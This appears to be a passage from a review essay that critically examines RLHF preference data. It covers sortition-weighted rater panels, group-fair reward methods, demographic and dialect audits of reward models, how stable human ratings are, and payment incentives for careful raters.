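Sana and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their conclusion that enforcing demographic representativeness brings a model closer to the public's values. The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel aim at the same demographic mix, so if the mix were responsible, both should have improved by similar amounts. The Soft Panel gained 2 points over an even contest with the unweighted model, and the Hard Panel gained 12. Some difference was to be expected, because the equivalence between the panels holds for the loss, and a model trained on one panel needn't behave like a model trained on the average of all panels. Still, most of the Hard Panel's lead probably comes from something other than its demographics.

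The result might be luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. A random sample of 145 people has a margin of error of about 8 points on an evenly split question, so a second panel that met the same quotas could have had noticeably different tastes. The paper's confidence intervals don't cover this because they reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, not in who was selected for the panel. Testing three sizes of model doesn't help much if all three learned from the same 145 people.

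Repetition could also explain the Hard Panel's lead. Every model got the same number of training steps, enough for two passes through all of PRISM. The Hard Panel supplied a tenth as many comparisons, so its model went through each one about 20 times and changed more from its starting point. To test whether this mattered, Sana and colleagues stopped training the Hard Panel and US-sample models once they had changed about as much as the others. The models still ranked in the same order, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. The Hard Panel's model is therefore unlikely to have won just because it changed more, although it still saw each comparison about 12 times.

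The Soft Panel's smaller gain is also hard to interpret, because two things changed at once. The unweighted model counted every comparison equally, so people who rated more had more influence. The Soft Panel removed that extra influence and added demographic weights. Without a third model that gives each rater an equal say and ignores demographics, nobody can tell which change produced the 52%.

The raters' nationality also complicates the conclusion. Only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and another 27 came from the UK. Yet the model trained on their ratings fitted an American constitution better than the model trained on the ratings of 230 Americans. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery protects people with rare combinations of traits, whom an ordinary stratified sample might miss. That could be true, but the result could also arise if the panel happened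 to have more careful raters or better prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters changed the prompts too.

GPT-5.2, the judge, wrote the questions and ranked the answers, and none of the people behind the constitution saw the questions or the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, so it was consistent, but it may not have read the clauses as their writers intended. It chose the longer answer in 54% of comparisons. Sana and colleagues are right that this preference is too mild to explain the main ranking, but it is larger than the Soft Panel's advantage over the unweighted model.

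The paper also reports that the advantage of panels grows with model size, but this depends on the comparison. The Hard Panel's lead over the unweighted model did not grow steadily; it was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 at the three sizes. Sana and colleagues get a rising figure by subtracting the average of the unweighted and US-sample models from the average of the two panels, and the US-sample model's lead over the unweighted model shrank from 0.33 to 0.19.

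A later version for the 2026 ICML conference, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds other panel sizes and a second dataset, and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still did best on PRISM. The Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. This fits the suspicion that the quality of raters' choices matters as well as their demographics. The missing control is simple but expensive. It would involve drawing several panels of 145 with quotas and several without, training a model on each, and checking whether the quota panels do better on average.

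The experiment shows that the choice of raters affected the model. Llama models that had the same starting point but were trained on different subsets of one survey gave answers that a judge could reliably tell apart.

### Keeping the groups' scores apart

Weighting changes how much each group counts, but the result is still one score for everybody. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others introduced in 2024, fits a separate reward model to each group. Training then tries to raise the average score of whichever group is worst off:

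maximise, over possible systems, the smallest of the groups' average scores (minus the usual penalty for changing the system too much)

Weighting and MaxMin reflect different ideas of fairness. Weighting gives a group that makes up 5% of the population 5% of the influence, while MaxMin can let that group largely determine the outcome if it is the least satisfied. We can't determine which is right by changing how we sample raters.

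Finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores between groups. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so raising all of one group's scores by the same amount could move it from last place to first without changing any prediction. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) recognise this problem in *SharedRep-RLHF* and address it by assuming that every group's score is a weighted sum of the same known features of the text, with limits on the weights.

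Their main, more practical complaint is that MaxMin, a method meant to protect minorities, works worst for small ones. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is poor and the system optimizes for a bad estimate of what the group wants. They repeated one of the original experiments, in which a simulated majority likes positive film reviews and a simulated minority likes short ones. The minority's satisfaction fell as its share of the data shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share was at least about 20%.

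SharedRep-RLHF tries to fix this by having the groups share most of their reward model. The model learns a common set of features from everyone's choices, and each group gets only its own small set of weights on those features. If people in both groups dislike rambling, the model can learn to recognize it from the majority's data. The theoretical bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, rather than the number from the group alone. For a group with 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this makes the bound ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

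The gains in practice were smaller and less consistent. In a second test with film reviews, SharedRep averaged 0.69 and MaxMin 0.59 for a minority supplying 1% of the data, compared with 0.81 for a system trained on the group's true scores. On school mathematics problems, where the simulated majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions, SharedRep scored 0.29 and MaxMin 0.14 when the minority's share was 5%, but MaxMin scored slightly higher at 15% and 20%. Sharing helps most when a group is too small to learn about separately, and hinders learning once the group has enough data of its own.

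These groups were simulated with formulas for length, positivity and so on. Both methods also require data on who belongs to which group, or a way to infer it from people's choices. Neither can fit a group's preferences without raters from that group.

### Auditing finished reward models

Retraining requires a dataset that records who made each choice. Most reward models come without one, but anyone can download an open reward model and see which answers it scores highly.

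Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured how far these percentages were from the real answers of 60 demographic groups in the US. Suppose a question has four answers running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If a model's scores convert to 40, 30, 20 and 10% and a group's real answers are 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the alignment is 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

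How well the scores matched people overall depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test using PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly consistent between reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The scores most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

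That result is surprising if reward models simply reproduce their raters' preferences, because graduates dominated the few rater pools whose education is on record. The way alignment is measured may explain it. A reward model that scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally will have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10. Any reward model that gives fairly even scores would therefore appear to represent groups with mixed opinions better than groups with strong shared beliefs. Consistent with this, Elle found that people with more extreme ideologies and members of certain religions ranked low. Comparing each reward model with an artificial one that scores all answers equally would show how much of the pattern this effect explains.

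Elle also tried steering the reward models toward a particular group's opinions, for example by adding a short description of a person before the question. This barely helped, and most reward models matched the groups' opinions better without it. A developer probably can't make up for a narrow pool of raters by describing the missing people in the prompt.

Mire and colleagues tested how accurately 17 reward models judge text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers. Then they counted how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

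Some individual failures were serious. One reward model scored a refusal higher when a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

A second test was less clear. On the translated texts, every reward model scored mainstream English above African American Language, often by a wide margin. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Some of the earlier translations were produced partly by rules that had scored only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in a previous evaluation, so the reward models may partly have given clumsy writing lower scores. The human texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which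 reward models don't normally score. The drop in accuracy is the more reliable finding, because both answers in a pair had gone through the same translation.

The reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream English when the prompt itself was in African American Language. This may not go against users' wishes. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less desirable when it used that language than when it used standard English.

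The audit closest to the question of representation is Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, because it uses people's own ratings of AI answers. For every pair of answers that a PRISM participant had rated, Li and colleagues checked whether a reward model put the two in the same order as that person did. They calculated the rate of agreement for each group, and for each trait they subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest. They did this for nine reward models and nine traits, including these:

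| Trait | Gap between best- and worst-matched groups | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8 to 16 points | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 4 to 8 points | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 3 to 8 points | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1 to 5 points | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 1 to 6 points | 4 of 9 |
| Education | 3 to 6 points | 2 of 9 |

The measure exaggerates these gaps, which look large next to the weak effects of demographics on individual ratings. It compares the two most extreme groups, and the more small groups a trait has, the further apart the extremes will be by chance. Religion has several small groups, such as followers of folk religions. The significance tests also appear to treat every comparison as independent, although each PRISM participant supplied dozens, which would make small p-values too easy to get.

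Lower agreement doesn't have to mean that a reward model reflects other people's values. Participants chose their own topics, so one group may have asked questions whose available answers were nearly equal in quality, which would make its choices hard to predict. Some people may also have used the rating slider less carefully than others.

### Why an audit can't blame the raters

Li and colleagues suggest that differences by location come from the uneven distribution of labelling work around the world, and that gender and education matter less because raters are fairly balanced on those traits. This is a guess, because they had no records of the raters who trained the nine models. Their explanation for education is probably wrong, since many of the raters in the OpenAI and Anthropic pools were graduates.

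A reward model starts out as a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, and this affects its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that a developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The raters can't explain this difference, since they were the same for both models.

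Christian and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested ten leading reward models on 27 positive versions of the prompt. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships. On 27 negative versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the models' scores reflect different values. The original language models already showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce these words, before any preference training.

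Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing, but it mostly disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons or more. The same amount of data did not close the gap between either of these models and a third, Alibaba's Qwen. So raters can partly override the starting point with enough comparisons. The tests cover one-word answers and a few broad kinds of value, and the gap might be smaller or larger for the paragraphs that chatbots write.

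This matters less for the sortition experiment, in which every model of a given size started from the same Llama model, than for an audit, which compares reward models with different starting points, training data and methods. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that each of eight leading reward models scored groups differently, and that most showed very similar patterns, with correlations above 0.8. The paper suggests similar training data and algorithms as the cause. Raters with similar biases could be part of the cause, but so could related underlying language models.

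Prompts can shift scores as well. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model by having it score the same answer twice, changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The answer systematically scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. If every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus, the bonus does no harm in training because the answers' ranking doesn't change. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the demographic version of the prompt it was scoring, which teaches a system to answer people differently.

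The instructions given to raters also affect the reward model. If a company tells its raters to prefer correct spelling and standard grammar, its reward model may penalise African American Language. Replacing the raters with a representative sample of Americans who follow the same instructions might change very little. Some audited reward models didn't learn mainly from people. Starling, one of the seven in Elle's study, was trained on rankings by GPT-4.

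Li and colleagues' results contain a hint that the preference data matter. Two of their reward models start from the same language model, Mistral 7B, but were trained on different data. The gap between religious groups was 15 points for one and 10 for the other, and the gap between locations was 8 and 5. However, the prompts, answers, instructions and raters all changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

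To isolate the raters' effect on the model, researchers would need to have different groups judge the same answers and train a separate reward model on each group's choices, keeping everything else fixed. The existing datasets aren't quite suited to this. In DICES, all the raters judged the same conversations, but 350 conversations are too few to train a generally useful reward model. PRISM is much larger, but each participant rated answers to their own questions.

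## Repeated and reworded questions: how stable the ratings are

Even a well-chosen pool of raters is of little use if its members would answer differently tomorrow, or if a small change in wording would change their ratings. The simplest test of stability is to ask the same people the same question twice. Few preference datasets include repeated questions, because developers rarely pay raters to judge the same pair of answers again.

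### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be responding at random. Converse argued that they had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results a lot.

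In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people may care about the things they are comparing but have no ready-made ranking of them, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Small details can then change their answer. Some people pick A over B when choosing between them, yet give B the higher score when they rate each one. Many also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

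Some instability is harmless, because the Bradley–Terry model already assumes people choose partly at random. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the model represents as a score gap of 1.1. Non-attitudes do more damage. If 80% of the people with a view prefer A, but 30% of raters have no view and click at random, A wins only 71% of the time and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Constructed preferences can be even worse, because the wording or screen layout may push everyone in the same direction.

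### Near-identical questions in two datasets

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, an ICML paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for accidental repeats in the PRISM dataset, whose participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), whose US raters rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

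One analysis used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures overstate the inconsistency. The search in PRISM matched prompts, not answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most pairs, then, a participant had scored different answers differently, which isn't a contradiction.

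An appendix to the paper gives a very different count for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff, with 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't reconcile the two counts. Four answers to one opening message form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give up to about 48,000 pairs. The larger count therefore probably comes mostly from people scoring several answers to one message differently, as PRISM had asked them to do. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs. This is much closer to the 55% than to the 20%, so it probably has the same flaw.

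The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged the prompts in three pairs to be equivalent requests and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researcher had judged more harmful.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On these, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

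| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Second wording | Raters who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app question by over 30 points, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average barely changed. A developer who needs only the average could accept that. The reactor question is more worrying because the average moved by 15 points. One rater gave the first wording 100 and the second 0. But it is debatable whether the two prompts are equivalent. The first is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, while the second is about how to maximise power output, which sounds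 more like an ordinary engineering goal even though it also involves suppressing automatic shutdowns.

### One greeting, three scores

For a closer look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these by hand into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | The same rater's scores |
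|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact (the rater misread or misunderstood the task) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

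Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting are hard to explain by any opinion about it. The scores for the neutral reply about Kanye West are easier to explain, because a person might find the reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

Forty-four cases are too few to support the percentages, and three of them may come from the greeting alone, since three scores form three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues classified every inconsistency on a greeting or other small talk as a non-attitude, and none on a subjective or political subject. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it comes partly from their method, which used the subject to decide whether a real preference was plausible. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, and don't report how many people gave identical answers the same score twice.

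Some of these cases may also arise because PRISM participants saw each answer next to others. A good greeting might get 100 beside three poor ones and 50 beside a better one. If a participant scores all the answers lower on a bad day, their order stays the same, so a change in scores doesn't necessarily mean the participant would choose a different answer.

### Inconsistent raters and harm verdicts

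The paper's most striking result is that removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated questions for this. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

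A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for one theme vary about as much as their scores in general. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so inconsistency isn't neutral noise.

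But the ratio can't distinguish a rater whose scores are unstable from one who draws finer distinctions between prompts. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about cruelty to animals, ranging from mild to sadistic. A rater who gives all five 100 has zero variance and looks perfectly consistent. Another who gives them 40, 60, 70, 85 and 100 looks less consistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. The first rater also has the higher average, so part of the link between consistency and severity may be built into the measure. Dividing by a rater's overall variance corrects for people who bunch all their scores together, but not for people who give 100 to everything dangerous and 0 to everything harmless.

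The paper's own analysis adds to this doubt, since it found that the ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between raters. We'd expect that if the ratio mostly reflected how varied the prompts in each theme were.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts of different pools. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to about 18.6% of 150. Drawing panels from a random half would also reverse some close verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. They say it remains an open question whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

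### Is it just carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They also note that inconsistency depends on the wording and the kind of content, whereas random clicking would affect everything equally. The second argument is stronger, and the table of equivalent prompts supports it, since only 5% of raters changed their ratings greatly on the Goldman Sachs question.

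Still, a participant who moves the slider without thinking could easily give a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Attention checks catch people who never read the question, but not people who read most questions and skip the boring ones. The cause makes little difference to how useful a rating is for training, but it does affect the remedy, because better pay or stricter checks might fix carelessness but can't help when someone has no opinion about a greeting.

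### Choosing the same kidney patient twice

Planned repeats give cleaner evidence than accidental ones. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants did up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their traits reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

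In the larger of two studies, 52 people completed enough sessions to be included. On three easy comparisons, where nearly everyone agreed, people picked their own usual choice over 99% of the time. On three controversial ones, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

Someone with a stability of 86%, who picks one patient 86% of the time, will still contradict themselves on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Random answers also score well above zero. Someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would have a stability of about 59% on average.

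Repeated questions help to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. One controversial comparison split the answers 53 to 47. If everyone had been nearly indifferent, people would have stuck with their usual choice only about 59% of the time. They actually did so 86% of the time, so most of the split came from disagreement between people.

The instability seems to come from difficulty with close decisions rather than from haste. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one of them). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much each trait mattered to each person, and found that people were least stable when those estimates made the two patients nearly equal. These participants were probably more careful than most raters, since they had approval ratings of at least 98% on Prolific and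 had stayed for at least 300 comparisons.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They varied the difficulty from the easiest comparisons, where seven of the eight traits favoured one patient, to the hardest, where four favoured each. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

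Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether people changed how they decided. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation with time was weak, at −0.12. When the researchers trained a model on each person separately, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their answers and their models than for stable participants. This is partly inevitable, since random variation in answers can't be predicted, but for some of these people the predictions also got worse over time.

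Many participants relied on fewer traits as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and considered only the trait they cared about most. Or they may have worked out what they believed by making dozens of decisions, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that reflect clearer beliefs, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Asking participants for their reasons might help distinguish the two.

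Similar tests on AI answers are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. When they had originally called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had chosen "much better". Ratings were more stable in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating came within one point of the original, even with the order reversed. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, and one point is still a fairly large difference on a five-point scale.

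### An option the Moral Machine left out

People can also give perfectly repeatable answers that depend on how the question is asked. The Moral Machine, the website about driverless-car accidents, made visitors choose which group would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing this choice made people look more willing to discriminate than they are.

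About 2,350 people in the US and UK took part, in samples roughly matched to each population. One randomly chosen group had to decide, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat both equally. Among those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, although sparing the young was among the strongest preferences on the Moral Machine. The main exception was the number of victims, as most people still wanted cars to save more lives.

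When gender is the only difference between two groups, even a tiny leaning is enough to decide the answer, so the 87.7% doesn't show a strong preference for saving women. On the Moral Machine, where the groups usually differed in other ways too, the preference for women was weak.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that Bigman and Gray's own wording was loaded. The first two options mentioned killing, but the option to treat people equally did not. They said it could just as accurately have been to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, in which the equal-treatment option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6%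 still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The first study recruited from Prolific and the second from MTurk, so the change of wording may not account for the whole fall.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each preference, which they could put in the middle to express indifference. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the middle. The only clear reversal was on social status. People had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas, but they mostly chose equality on the sliders.

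The sliders are useful evidence, but the software started each one at the preference it had estimated from the visitor's answers to the dilemmas, and people tend to stay near a starting value. Visitors had also just made 13 forced choices, which may have gotten them used to thinking that age should count.

The results on saving the young still conflict, and neither is obviously wrong. Someone can believe that cars should ignore age and still save the child when forced to choose. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but a developer who wants rules for driverless cars needs to know whether people want anyone to act on that leaning, which the extra option shows. Comparisons of chatbot answers have the same weakness when raters can't say that both answers are unacceptable or that the difference doesn't matter.

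### Changing the instructions or the medium

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's choices. Their participants compared short clips of a car in a simple game. The car lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The car might have earned more points so far in one clip but driven better towards the goal in the other, so participants had two reasonable ways to choose.

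The researchers tried showing participants the relevant numbers, training them to apply one of the two standards, and changing only the question. The numbers and the training brought choices close to whichever standard the researchers wanted. Changing the question also worked, but only for some standards in some settings. The training didn't carry over to an unfamiliar setting, perhaps because applying it there was too tiring.

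The points were the same for everyone, so the experiment changed only how people turned a fixed goal into a choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a useful tool, because developers can teach raters to choose in the way the training formula assumes. Two pools of raters with identical values can therefore also produce different reward models. The conflict in this game hardly arises when people compare single chatbot answers, but it could matter for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

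Whether people read or hear an answer can also affect their judgement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. One group of Americans read the answers, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each answer. The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

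Some of that disagreement would also have occurred between two groups of readers, especially when the answers were nearly equal, but the study had no second group of readers to measure how much. In a statistical test that allowed for differences between raters, speech still changed preferences on particular prompts. Long answers gained less from their length when people heard them, probably because listeners can't skim. Both groups favoured whichever answer came second, by 2.6 points out of 100. Mixing the order balances out this bias in the average but doesn't remove it from individual choices.

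### Tired or distressed raters

Raters' mental state might also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

They work through how this would affect a reward model. Suppose raters make a fraction f of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by δ. The recorded preference for that answer then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this shift, because strain biases raters in the same direction.

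The comforting answer gains an advantage of about 0.12 in Bradley–Terry scores, which reinforcement learning can magnify. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original system. The odds more than triple when λ is 0.1.

All of this is hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and the evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work. They offer five testable predictions, including that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could test that one. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings stayed stable over a session of about 20 comparisons, even as people got faster. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary tiredness,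 but the study excluded upsetting material, and a single session can't show the effects of months of exposure to it.

### What repetition can't detect

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. They estimate that 500 repeats at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but too few to rank careful raters. For a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

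An exact repeat doesn't catch everything, and some faults need a different test:

| Fault | Does an exact repeat reveal it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, or careless clicking | Yes | The repeat itself; a "no preference" button helps to separate the two |
| Dependence on wording | No | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
| A bias towards the answer shown last | No | Swap the order |
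| A missing option | No | Offer the option to a random half of the raters |
| Lasting strain | No, if conditions stay the same | Compare raters before and after a change in their work |
| Different readings of the question | No | Ask separate questions, or interview raters |

Different readings are a particular problem for preference data because instructions rely on words like "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to someone whose father has died, one explaining how to register the death and the other offering sympathy. If 60 take "helpful" to mean informative and 40 supportive, the vote will split 60 to 40, and everyone will vote the same way next week. A developer would conclude that people have stable but conflicting values, and might build a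 system that adapts to each group. Yet if the raters were asked separately which reply is more informative and which is more comforting, all 100 might agree on both.

Repetition can't detect lying either. A rater who gives the same false answer every time looks perfectly stable.

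## Theory of incentives: when an honest rating pays

A rater may click at random to finish sooner, or may read both answers, form an opinion, and report a different one because that pays better or pushes the system in a direction they like. These problems need different solutions, because payment rules that make raters careful don't necessarily make them truthful.

### Paying raters to be careful

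Suppose a contractor earns 20 cents per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes two minutes, so careful work pays $6 an hour. Clicking at random takes 20 seconds and pays $36 an hour. A flat rate per comparison therefore rewards speed. The company can't see how hard a rater is thinking, so it has to infer effort from the answers.

A common remedy is to hide check questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose a batch of 20 comparisons includes five check questions, and the company pays a $4 bonus for getting all five right. A careful rater who gets each one right 95% of the time earns the bonus 77% of the time (0.95⁵), while someone who guesses earns it 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The careful rater earns an extra $2.97 on average but spends an extra 33 minutes, which works out to about $5.35 an hour. Some people would accept that rate and others would go on guessing. Longer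 batches need larger bonuses because being careful takes more extra time.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. The company announces the base pay, the bonus and the test. The rater then decides how much effort to make by weighing the likely pay against the work involved. In one version of the model, effort is the share of comparisons that the rater reads carefully, and the rater answers the rest at random.

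Adding check questions helps less than one might expect. With 100 checks and a pass mark of 80, a rater with 95% accuracy almost always passes. But a rater who relaxes to 87% still passes about 98% of the time, so the last eight points of accuracy earn the rater almost nothing. The company can raise the pass mark, but then some careful raters will miss the bonus through bad luck. People generally dislike uncertain wages, so the company has to pay them more to accept the risk.

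Liu and colleagues measure the risk by the variance of the pass-or-fail result for a rater who makes the effort the company wants. This variance would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, n, if raters' effort were fixed, but it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when raters adjust their effort to the test. In the second case, going from 25 checks to 100 makes the variance about 2.4 times smaller, ignoring constants.

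The theory also suggests that a good check, which Liu and colleagues call a golden question, should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work, so that raters can't save their effort for the checks. They propose using an existing reward model to find comparisons where one answer is clearly better, perhaps with experts reviewing the selection. They tested a reward model on six preference datasets, and on most of them its choice matched the recorded one in over 90% of its most confident cases.

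They then ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, who picked the safer of two answers. Each rater made nine comparisons, including two checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. For half of the raters, the checks were golden questions. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to pick.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons: raters who passed | Raters who failed |
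|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

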